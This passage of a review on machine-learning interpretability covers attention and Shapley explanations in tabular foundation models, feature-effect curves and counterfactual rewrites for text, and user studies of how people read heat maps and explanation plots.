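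Dubbeldam and colleagues argue that the relationships between columns do matter, because most of the models predicted better when retrained with attention or messages allowed only between related columns. The benefit was clearest with few training rows. This shows that building the relationships into a model can help, but not that an unrestricted model uses them.

The two FT-Transformer tests are therefore compatible. The summary token's attention may rank columns fairly well on average even if the other attention weights give no useful information about how columns are related.

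### What attention tracks in foundation models

Kolberg and colleagues continued training TabPFN v2 on very wide synthetic tables, producing a model that can handle more than 30,000 columns. They score each column by the attention it receives from the label token, averaged over rows, heads and layers.

To test the scores, they generated tables with 50 rows and between 200 and 5,000 columns, of which only three, five or seven were informative. Attention found about as many of the informative columns as the importance scores of a random forest did. On real cancer data, they looked up the ten genes with the highest scores for each of four cancers:

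| Cancer | Direct link in the literature | General link to cancer | No known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ovarian | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-grade glioma | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sarcoma | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The breast cancer result may be less impressive than it looks, because the table has no comparison with ten randomly chosen genes. A search of the large cancer literature might find a general link for many of those too. Such a search also tests only plausibility, since a gene's role in cancer doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

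Hu and Ghelichi (April 2026) ran a cleaner test on TabPFN in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*. They gave it 1,500 labelled rows with two informative columns, then added random columns until there were 512 in total. The two informative columns always received the most attention, and the predictions stayed accurate. As with shortcut tokens planted in text, the model must have used those two columns to be accurate.

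Attention may not rank the informative columns highest if other columns carry the same information. When Hu and Ghelichi replaced some of the random columns with nonlinear transformations of the informative ones, the new columns sometimes displaced an informative one from the top two. Accuracy did not change. The model may have relied on the new columns, in which case the attention map was right, but the experiment can't show whether it did. In one example with eight correlated columns, SHAP also ranked one of the informative columns below the top two.

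The choice of layer also matters. In Hu and Ghelichi's basic eight-column example, attention in layer 3 was mainly on the label, and it settled on the informative columns only towards layer 12.

Hu and Ghelichi call their findings mechanistic evidence, but they changed only the data, as did Kolberg and colleagues in their tests of attention. Both studies show that attention tends to be high where the information is, but neither shows that the model's prediction depends on it.

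### Changing the computation itself

In June 2026, Gupta and colleagues removed the output of one attention head at a time from TabPFN-2.5 and measured how much the prediction changed. The regression model has 18 layers, each with three column-attention heads.

On y = a·b + c, removing Head 2 in the first layer had the largest effect, at 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing either of the other heads. Head 0's attention in the same layer was just as narrow. Both scored 0.22 on a scale from 0 (all the weight on one token) to 1 (weight spread evenly). But removing Head 0 from that layer had almost no effect. Someone who chooses a head to display because its map looks sharp could therefore pick one that hardly matters.

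The layer where Head 2 had its largest effect also changed with the task, from the first layer to layer 16 when the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns. Gupta and colleagues also used patching, which copies a head's output from a normal run into a run with altered inputs, to see whether the prediction recovers. On the 50-column task, copying the outputs of two heads in late layers moved the predictions further from those of the normal run. Two synthetic datasets are too few to assign fixed roles to particular heads.

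Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, used probes to look for the product a·b in the internal vectors of TabPFN v2. A probe is a simple linear classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a model's vectors. One probe recovered the product well from the middle layers, and another recovered the final answer by layer 5, several layers before the model's own output layer could decode it. Probing doesn't change the model, so it shows that the information is present but not that later layers use it.

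Head-importance scores combine gradients with a test by removal. In August 2026, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, scored each head as

I = E | A · ∂L/∂A |

where A is the head's output, L is the training loss and E is the average over training rows. This is gradient times input with a head in place of a token, and the absolute value removes the sign. They used TransTab, a transformer that they trained separately on each of 40 datasets, so it isn't a foundation model of the TabPFN kind.

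They then removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 of its 48 heads. In 116 of the 160 combinations of dataset and number of heads (72.5%), accuracy was highest when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. Random removal was best in 33, and removing the highest-scoring heads first in 11. If the scores were meaningless, each order would win about a third of the time. The scores are therefore informative about which heads matter, although the four results from each dataset are not independent. They don't identify important columns. The important heads were scattered across layers and differed between datasets, so a head worth inspecting for one table may be useless for another.

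### Weakening the messages from one column

Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing whether particular columns exert their influence through column attention. Their September 2026 paper starts from the observation that useless columns hurt some released models more than others. When they added seven useless columns for every real one in 42 datasets, the median R² of TabDPT fell by 0.071, compared with 0.001 for TabPFN v2.

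They explain why separate column tokens might help with a simple linear task. Let cⱼ measure the association between column j and the outcome in the context. If the columns are uncorrelated, the best estimate of column j's coefficient is

ηⱼ = λ · qⱼ · cⱼ

where λ shrinks all the estimates and qⱼ is the probability, given the whole context, that column j matters. If every column matters, qⱼ is always 1 and the model can treat all columns alike. If only a few do, it needs a different qⱼ for each column and each new table. Suppose two columns have associations of 0.8 and 0.1, with λ = 0.9. Without the probabilities, their coefficients are 0.72 and 0.09. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, they are about 0.71 and 0.001, so the second column practically disappears.

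Zhao and colleagues trained small models on identical tasks, and the results fit this account. The model with column tokens came much closer to the best possible predictions when only one of the ten columns mattered, but had almost no advantage when all ten did.

The intervention weakens one column's contribution to the other tokens in a chosen layer. Column attention normally sums αⱼvⱼ over all columns, where αⱼ is the attention weight on column j and vⱼ is its value vector. Zhao and colleagues reduced one of these terms by 10% without changing the weights, then ran the rest of the network and measured how much each column's coefficient changed in the model's predictions. Unlike an attention map, this test takes the value vectors into account.

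TabPFN v2 required weakening columns in pairs. Reducing the messages from the pair with the relevant column mainly changed that pair's coefficients. In the last layer of the rows being predicted, the coefficients were 2.3 times as sensitive to weakening this pair as to weakening an irrelevant one, relative to each column's association with the outcome. The same messages had 8.9 times as much effect in the rows being predicted as in the context rows.

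This is good evidence that column attention helps control how much each column counts, at least in linear tasks with uncorrelated columns. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have found where the model determines which columns are relevant. The concentration in one layer and one set of rows suggests that averaging attention over all layers and rows, as Kolberg and colleagues do, may hide much of what matters.

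### Shapley values from the model itself

Instead of interpreting attention weights, Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built a foundation model that produces Shapley values with each prediction. Their model, ShapPFN, computes its output as a base value plus one contribution for each column:

f(x) = base + Σⱼ φⱼ(x)

Attention has already mixed the columns, so each contribution φⱼ can depend on all of them, and writing the output as a sum isn't enough to make the contributions meaningful. For f = x₁x₂, for example, the model could assign the whole product to φ₁ and nothing to φ₂, whereas each Shapley value is half the product if the columns are independent and average zero.

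ShapPFN therefore has an extra training objective. For a random set of columns s, the software keeps their values, fills in the other columns from K randomly chosen rows and averages the K predictions. Training penalises the squared difference

( base + Σⱼ∈s φⱼ(x) − average prediction with only s known )²

with a weight that depends on the size of the set.

Sena and Azevedo compared the contributions with those from KernelSHAP, a method in the SHAP framework that estimates Shapley values from predictions on many such sets. The average R² between the two was 0.963 over 14 datasets. Without the extra objective it was 0.179, although the architecture was the same and the contributions still added up exactly to the prediction.

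Explaining 50 rows took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. A few slow datasets account for most of KernelSHAP's average, but its median of about two minutes is still far too slow for interactive use. All 14 datasets had few columns because KernelSHAP would have taken too long on wider tables, so there is no comparable evidence for those.

These explanations apply to ShapPFN and not to TabPFN v2, which predicts more accurately. On a standard benchmark, ShapPFN's average ROC AUC was 0.848 and TabPFN v2's was 0.872. The extra objective doesn't seem to cause the gap, since a similar small model without it also scored 0.848. ShapPFN's training fills in missing columns with values from other rows, so when columns are correlated, its feature contributions also rely on predictions for implausible applicants.

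The contributions also don't provide a single curve for each column, because two applicants with the same income can have different contributions for income if the rest of their rows differ. A column's effect can be read as a single curve only if its contribution depends on that column alone, as in a generalised additive model without pair terms. The curve would then match both the PD and the ALE curve, apart from a constant, but the model couldn't represent any interactions.

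### Drawing PD and ALE curves for these models

Partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots work unchanged on transformers for tables, including foundation models. The software alters the original column before any grouping or preprocessing, so it doesn't matter how the model turns columns into tokens. Zhao and colleagues drew PD curves for TabPFN v2 and TabDPT, using five values for each column. TabDPT's curves for useless columns varied more than TabPFN v2's, which agreed with their other tests.

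They altered only the rows being predicted and kept the context fixed. This is essential because also setting every income in the context to €20,000 would remove the information from which the model learns how income relates to default. Each point on the curve would then describe a different predictor.

Feature-effect plots need as many predictions for a foundation model as for any other model, but each prediction can take much more computation, because a foundation model has to use the context, while a fitted tree ensemble no longer needs its training data. KernelSHAP also uses only predictions, and its running times show how quickly the computation can grow. ALE needs fewer predictions, which is therefore a greater advantage for foundation models than for trees.

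For most models, a bootstrap interval that includes differences between trained models requires retraining for every sample, but a foundation model only needs a resampled context. The applicants used to draw the curve should probably not be in that context, because the model could use the label of an almost identical row.

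## Drawing feature-effect curves for text

A feature-effect curve needs values that can be ordered along its horizontal axis, and words have no natural order. The numbers in an embedding can be ordered, but a single one has no plain meaning, and setting the 37th number to 0.4 in every token would produce vectors that don't match any word. Properties such as length or politeness can also be ordered, but it is rarely possible to change one and keep the rest of the text fixed. For example, doubling the length of a film review means adding words, which also changes the review's content.

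Software for drawing these curves usually avoids the problem. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program that draws partial dependence (PD) plots for tables but not for images or for features whose values are all unique. Raw reviews are normally all unique, so the program would not draw a plot for them.

*Predicting Legal Proceedings Status* (2020) comes close to applying feature-effect curves directly to text. Its neural network compares the tokens of legal texts with learned vectors called filters, and each comparison gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. Because these similarities are ordered, the paper could plot the predicted probability of a class against them. The curve does explain the network that processes the text, but a reader still has to work out what the filter detects, and a chosen set of similarities may not match any text that someone could write.

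### Turning the text into a table

A more common approach is to compute features from each text, such as word counts, length, topic shares or emotion scores, and train a tabular model on them. PD and accumulated local effects (ALE) then work as they do for any other table.

So (2020), in *What Emotions Make One or Five Stars?*, drew such curves for 20,238 Amazon reviews of electronic products. Sentiment-analysis software scored each review for emotions such as joy, trust and fear, and for positive and negative feeling overall. A random forest then predicted the star rating from these scores and a few other columns. Its partial dependence (PD) curves looked odd. The curve for positive feeling was flat, those for anger, fear and sadness fell only slightly, and the one for trust fell when it should have risen.

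So attributes this to the many reviews with the same rating. In predicting the exact number of stars, the best model was right 72.9% of the time, but always guessing the most common rating would have been right 64.4% of the time. That may be part of the explanation, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the forest made a mistake. Joy and positive feeling probably overlap, so the forest could have relied on joy and made little use of the other score. Opposite effects in different reviews could also have cancelled out.

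The curves describe a forest whose only inputs were the sentiment software's scores. If the software misread "not happy" as joy, the forest had no data that could reveal the mistake. A transformer given the text of the same reviews might respond to positive feeling quite differently, and these curves would provide no evidence about its response.

Few ALE curves for text have been published, and none seem to apply ALE to raw text. The nearest case is *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, November 2026), which described short English excerpts by 46 features, such as the number of tokens and the share of pronouns. A random forest used these features to predict a property of a language model's internal vectors, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary around a given excerpt. ALE showed whether the forest's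 prediction rose or fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a feature. In the early layers of all three language models, the prediction rose with the number of tokens. In the middle layers, it fell as common nouns became more frequent and words became longer.

ALE suits such features because many of them are correlated. But the curves describe the forest, which accounted for only 25% to 55% of the variation, depending on the model and layer. Anyone who uses a tabular model as a stand-in for a transformer should report how much of the variation it accounts for, since the curves can't show behaviour that the stand-in fails to reproduce.

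Changing one derived feature at a time can also create impossible rows. Topic shares add up to one, so if software raises the share of "sport" from 0.1 to 0.6 without changing the others, the total becomes 1.5. Shrinking the other shares fixes the total, but the curve then shows the effect of replacing other topics with sport.

The columns of a well-known spam dataset record how often certain words and characters occur in an email. CoCalc's *spam tree ensemble interpret.ipynb* contains code to plot PD curves of the log-odds of spam for four of these columns. According to the documentation page *spam*, the word "george" indicates a legitimate email because the legitimate emails came from particular people's work and personal mail. A curve that falls as "george" becomes more frequent would therefore be correct for a model trained on these data, but useless for most other people's inboxes.

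### Adding exclamation marks to an email

The number of exclamation marks is an unusual feature because software can change it in the text itself. This makes it possible to draw a curve for any spam classifier, including a transformer.

Suppose there are ten emails. Six are ordinary messages, four with no exclamation marks and two with one. The other four are sales messages, two with two marks and two with three. In the training data, emails with two or more marks were always spam, so the classifier has learned to treat several marks as strong evidence. The first two rows of the table give its log-odds of spam for each type of email, and the last two give the resulting curves, both starting from zero:

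| | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks | 3 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sales email | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| PD, rise from 0 marks | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| ALE, rise from 0 marks | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

For PD, the software gives all ten emails the same number of marks and averages the scores. For each step in ALE, it adds or removes a single mark, and only in emails already close to that step. The step from two marks to three, for example, uses only the four sales emails, whose scores each change by 0.5. The step from one to two uses two ordinary emails, whose scores change by 3, and two sales emails, whose scores change by 0.5, so the average change is 1.75.

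The curves differ most at the last step, where PD rises by 2.0 and ALE by 0.5. Ordinary emails with three marks account for 1.8 of PD's rise, although the data contains no such emails. ALE still creates some unfamiliar emails, because it gives two ordinary emails a second mark.

For someone worried about losing a message that says "Happy birthday!!!", the relevant row of the table is the first, where the score rises from −3 to 3. PD gives some indication of this problem, while ALE mostly hides it.

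The exclamation marks could all go at the end of the email or replace full stops throughout it. A tokenizer may encode "!!!" as one token, so the third mark might replace a token instead of adding one. For a tabular model, editing the text can give a different result from editing the exclamation-mark column. If the table also has a column for the email's length, adding three marks to the text changes that column too, whereas an ordinary PD plot would leave it unchanged.

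### Rewriting one attribute

Attributes such as the tone of a review require a real rewrite. The effect of an attribute is then the average change in prediction:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(text i with the attribute) − f(text i without it) ]

This equals the difference between two points on a PD curve, with rewritten texts in place of altered rows. As with PD, the average can hide opposite effects in different texts. Averaging only over texts that originally had the attribute, or only over those that lacked it, can give a different result.

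In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to do the rewriting. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked for versions that changed only one aspect: the food, service, ambiance or noise. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". This produced 15,089 texts. Five people checked each one, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the chosen aspect had changed as intended.

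Other people rated the texts from one to five stars, so the benchmark can compare a model's reactions with those of human readers. The table shows the average change when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The effects are in the same order in both, but the effect of service was about 45% larger for BERT than for people.

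They also tested whether existing explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the human edits. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts one prediction from the other.

### Letting a language model do the editing

Human edits are expensive, so later studies used language models to edit the text instead. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) compared the effects estimated from generated edits with those from CEBaB's human edits, for five sentiment models. Their error measure averages three distances between the two estimates and is zero for a perfect match. ChatGPT's edits had an error of 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included examples. A small model trained on human edits had an error of 0.28. Methods that search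 for a similar existing review had errors of 0.52 to 0.70, and choosing a review at random from those with the desired value gave 0.66. Averaging over ten edits of each review lowered the errors of the generated edits to between 0.24 and 0.29.

The ranking reversed in January 2026, when Toker, Calderon and colleagues, in *LIBERTy*, used generated texts instead of human edits as the reference. They wrote rules for how attributes influence one another and had GPT-4o turn each set of attributes into a text, such as a job applicant's personal statement. To change an attribute, they updated everything that depended on it and generated the text again with the same background details. Measured against these texts, edits by language models had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best search method, which uses a model fine-tuned on the same prediction task. A similar method had scored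 0.66 on CEBaB, no better than random choice.

Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB partly measured how well language models imitate human editing. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also test different things. In Toker and colleagues' rules for job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those as well. An editor who sees only the text cannot know these rules. The search methods also have an advantage because they choose from texts that the same rules produced. A careful minimal edit may still be the better test of how a classifier reacts when only the gender changes.

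The main practical difficulty is that language models change more than they should when rewriting text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the feature being studied. They studied reward models, which score the responses of language models. In one test, they measured how the score depended on whether a film review started with a vowel, which should make no difference. A review full of typos that began "It wsa great" scored −7.6, and the version rewritten to start with a consonant scored −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore appeared to lower the score by two points, but the rewrite had also removed the typos.

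Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the opening "It was great" but not the typos. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so comparing the two gives the correct effect of zero. The method also worked for measuring how length affects a sentiment classifier. Its estimate stayed near zero even when they selected the data so that long reviews were mostly positive, while estimates from a single rewrite drifted downwards.

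Rewriting twice works if the side effects are similar in both directions and their influence on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. That won't always be true. For example, a model might add sarcasm when asked to make a review negative but not when asked to make it positive.

Checking the edits for unintended changes helps too. In an example from *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), a language model is asked to change a papaya's softness and proposes "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya". The method then checks whether the edit also changed other attributes on a list, such as colour, and accepts it if there are few enough of these side effects. It misses changes to attributes that aren't on the list. For *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer examined 100 edits that a language model had already approved. The targeted feature was gone in 98 of them,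 and the correct label was unchanged in 94. Neither figure rules out other changes, such as corrected typos.

### Ranking words across many texts

Combining the saliency maps of many texts doesn't require editing the texts. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) computes integrated gradients for every text and averages each word's scores within a class. It repeats this with retrained classifiers and drops words that don't appear consistently, which removes some of the noise from training.

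The ranking of words depends heavily on how the formula treats common ones. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) compares several formulas, including the square root of the number of times a word is part of an explanation and the share of the word's occurrences that are part of one. Suppose "film" is part of the explanation in 100 of 10,000 occurrences, "superb" in 9 of 10, and a misspelt name in its only occurrence. Ranking by square root (10, 3 and 1) puts "film" first, while ranking by share (0.01, 0.9 and 1) puts the misspelt name first.

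A ranking also loses the context of each word. In the "not good" model, "good" has an integrated gradient of 2 by itself and 0 after "not", so the average of 1 describes neither case. Some methods also lose the direction of the effect. *TopEx* (2023), for example, adds up absolute values. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (2023), the top 50 words for positive film reviews included "dreadful" and "terribly" under one gradient method. For news articles, "Tuesday" and "Reuters" were among the top words for both world news and sport under two other methods. Ranking words separately for each topic, as in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers* (2023), restores a little of the context.

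A ranking of the words in a text cannot show the effect of a missing word. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tested a task in which one class always contained the name "John" and the other contained no first name. Texts in the second class had no such word to highlight, so the scores were spread more evenly over words that didn't determine the label. A curve of the model's output against the number of times "John" occurs would show the effect of the name's absence, because it includes a count of zero.

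## What readers take from heat maps and curves

Readers can misunderstand a heat map even when it is faithful to the model. Tests of faithfulness deliberately leave readers out, so finding out what people understand takes separate studies. These usually measure how much people like an explanation, how well they can predict the model's output with it, or whether it helps them make better decisions. A display can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Researchers have studied heat maps much more closely than PD or ALE plots.

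### Rating coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to a sentiment model. The shading was random, which separates the effect of the colour from that of the word. In a real heat map, the two are harder to separate because long or emotional words might actually matter more to the model.

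Colour had by far the largest effect on the roughly 7,400 ratings, as it should, but equally red words did not always get the same rating. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words sit in a larger coloured box. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 sentences.

Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly reported what they would have found important themselves. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. This is a serious problem because a heat map is most useful when it shows that a model relied on something people wouldn't expect.

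Participants also judged each word's colour relative to the rest of the sentence. This may be a sensible way to read most real heat maps, since rescaling usually leaves colours comparable only within a text, though Schuff and colleagues treat it as a distortion.

Two more studies repeated the test. One used a fact-checking task with 25 German speakers, and the other used English reviews coloured by integrated gradients. Colour and word length were the only factors that affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of a word's sentiment did not recur in the integrated gradients study, but that study collected only 3,000 ratings of ordinary heat maps.

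The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used 150 Wikipedia sentences, coloured at random for 64 participants and by SHAP values for 36. With random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left raised the importance rating of a moderately coloured word if the two formed a common phrase. For example, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important. Strongly coloured neighbours that were not part of the same phrase lowered the rating.

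With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Two of the three significant neighbour effects in the first experiment were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Neighbours therefore fairly clearly affect the ratings, but the direction is less clear.

### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections with the 60 participants in their integrated gradients study, who each saw 50 sentences in each of three formats. The first used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then weakened or strengthened those words' colours. This removed the upward drift during the session, but it replaced the original word-length effect with a different, equally distorting one.

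The second replaced the colours with a bar chart, which gives every word the same space whatever its length. The word-length effect almost disappeared, but most of the other effects remained, including the tendency to judge words relative to one another. Bars still seem the better choice, because they don't require predicting how a particular audience will misread colours.

### Highlighting sentences instead of words

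If people read words as parts of phrases, scoring larger units may be better. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, computed SHAP values for whole sentences by removing a sentence at a time from random subsets of the text. A text has far fewer sentences than words, so the estimates were more stable. When they repeated the calculation ten times, the top-scoring quarter of sentences changed less than the top-scoring quarter of words in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

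They also compared explanations from two equally trained BERT models. On film reviews, the two explanations had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases, but never the same top quarter of words. They then compared a trained model with one whose upper layers had random weights, a test in which low overlap is desirable. There was no overlap in 49% of cases for sentences and 8% for words.

The second result is less impressive than it looks. If a review has eight sentences, its top quarter contains two, and two random pairs share no sentence 54% of the time. Two random sets of 50 words out of 200 almost always share some. Chance can't explain the first result, since two random pairs of sentences would be identical only about 4% of the time. But for Wikipedia articles, the top words were more consistent between trained models than the top sentences were, for all four architectures.

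Zafar and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether Wikipedia articles were promotional. This measured people's decisions, not their ability to predict the model. One group saw no highlights, another saw highlighted words and a third saw highlighted sentences:

| Highlights | Film reviews, correct | Wikipedia, correct | Wikipedia, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
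| None | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that highlighted sentences are significantly more effective than highlighted words, but their tests of accuracy don't support this. The differences between the two had p-values of 0.03 and 0.10, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, people did best with no highlights. The paper suggests that highlights help only when a task is hard, but the differences in accuracy on the harder Wikipedia task could easily be due to chance.

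### Describing a heat map in words

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, turned heat maps into written explanations. One version filled in fixed templates with the highest-scoring words and phrases. For the other, GPT-3.5 received the text with a score after each word and explained the prediction freely. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then guessed what a BERT classifier had predicted and rated each explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 7:

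| Format | Film reviews, correct guesses | Film reviews, helpfulness | News topics, correct guesses | News topics, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.8% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 5.26 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 5.63 |

Ratings alone don't show how well an explanation helps people predict a model. Participants liked GPT-3.5's explanations best on both tasks, but on news topics they predicted the model's output slightly less accurately with them than with the other formats.

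GPT-3.5 also misreported the heat maps. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 55% of the explanations for film reviews and 23% of those for news. In one case it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but people could still prefer a fluent explanation to an accurate one.

The study compared the formats with one another but not with the plain text. Many of the correct guesses may have come from reading the review, since 87% of the judgements about film reviews in the study by Zafar and colleagues were correct without highlights. Guesses were less accurate when BERT was wrong, although explanations would be most valuable for predicting a model's mistakes. On news topics, accuracy in these cases fell to 70% with heat maps and 65% with GPT-3.5.

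### Curves compared with bars

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of effect curves. In the study, 438 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, saw seven decisions by a model that recommended loans. Each person saw one of six displays, including the ceteris-paribus profile, which is another name for a single ICE curve.

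People understood the curves much less well than the bars. Comprehension scores averaged 23.9 for the curves, 41.2 for LIME's bar charts and 39.7 for a SHAP bar display. Only a display of if-then rules scored lower, at 23.0.

However, the questions favoured bars. People had to say what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. With a curve, they had to work out a feature's importance from how much the line moved. No question was about what would happen if the applicant worked ten more hours a week, which a curve shows directly and a bar doesn't. The result is good evidence against using curves to communicate importance, but it doesn't show how well people read effects from them.

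The study also shows why trust is a poor measure of an explanation. The model favoured men, and people who understood it better trusted it less, mainly because they noticed the bias. In a follow-up experiment, Kaufman and colleagues changed a display to make the bias less noticeable, and trust rose although the model was just as unfair.

Other studies of curves are smaller or measure something else. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, asked ten novices and ten experts to create and analyse several kinds of explanation. For the PD plot, 90% completed the task. Most of the other results are ratings of satisfaction and trust, which tended to be higher among novices. These ratings don't show whether anyone drew a wrong conclusion from a curve.

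Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading 144 curves from generalised additive models. The number of kinks in a curve predicted the effort they reported. This is a reason to avoid unnecessary intervals in an ALE plot, although people may still misread a smooth curve that they find easy to read.

Experts don't always read explanations carefully. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) cites a finding that data scientists misuse tools such as SHAP and rely on them too much. For *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), Bobek, Rak and colleagues interviewed 39 people about explanations of a model that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. When shown a chart, some mushroom experts talked about mushroom biology instead of interpreting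 the chart. Some couldn't read it, and others thought its data were useless for identifying a species. The study covered SHAP and LIME but no PD, ICE or ALE plots.

### Causes and sparse data

There seem to be no controlled studies of how often readers mistake a PD or ALE curve for evidence about causes in the world. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) states that people often think causally about how outputs depend on inputs, and proposes curves that include the effects of one feature on the others. It does not test how people read existing plots.

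The best indirect evidence concerns counterfactual explanations, such as "if your income had been €5,000 higher, the model would have approved the loan". In two experiments with 364 people in total, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that these explanations changed people's beliefs about causes in the real world, even though the predictions didn't justify this. Telling people that such systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. Comparing two points on an ICE curve gives a reader much the same information as a counterfactual explanation, so a similar warning beside the curve would probably help.

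In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), participants looked at ordinary charts, rated how much they agreed with statements about correlation and causation, and explained the data in their own words. Researchers could ask the same questions about a PD plot to test directly what readers take from it.

It is also unclear whether readers notice when part of a curve rests on very few rows. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for analysing genetic sequences, draws a histogram of the data under each curve and advises users to check how many sequences support each change. This is sensible advice, but the paper doesn't show that people follow it.

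A useful test would cover both what a plot shows and what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested 200 people this way on explanations of logistic regression and decision trees. They were right about the unstated information more often for logistic regression than for decision trees. An equivalent question for a PD plot would be whether a steep section describes many applicants or hardly any.

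### Highlights and reliance on generated answers

*HoT* (2025) tests whether highlights help people catch a language model's mistakes. The model marks the facts that its reasoning uses, and people judge whether its answers to arithmetic and reading questions are correct. With highlights, they decided about 15 seconds faster, but the highlights also made them more inclined to believe an answer, whether or not it was correct.

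The value of such highlights therefore depends on how often the model is right. Suppose they raise the share of correct answers that people accept from 80% to 85%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 30% to 45%. If 90% of the answers are correct, people's overall accuracy rises from 79% to 82%. If only half are correct, it falls from 75% to 70%. *HoT* estimates an overall gain on real datasets, but highlights that raise average accuracy can still leave people worse off where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

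Later studies found less evidence of over-reliance. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that extracts evidence for the answers of web agents, AI systems that browse websites to complete a task. The tool made checking more efficient. Participants' final answers were correct more often with the tool than without it, both when the agent was right (96.4% versus 89.3%) and when it was wrong (67.9% versus 60.7%).

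Neither increase is convincing, because the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The percentages are consistent with 28 trials per combination, which would make each increase a difference of two trials. The study is too small to rule out over-reliance. Even when shown the evidence, participants submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the trials where the agent had made a mistake.

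People may also rely more on the source text than on the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, in which a model gave a verdict on each claim. Participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or no explanation, and could open two passages of evidence. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

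These were written explanations, so the result may not apply to highlights. People also can't check an explanation this way if they have no evidence to open. In the first, small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants considered ChatGPT's explanations important for judging its answers, but asking follow-up questions didn't make participants more accurate. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases. One participant reached the correct answer after noticing that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, 2008 and then 2006, and checking the facts one by one.
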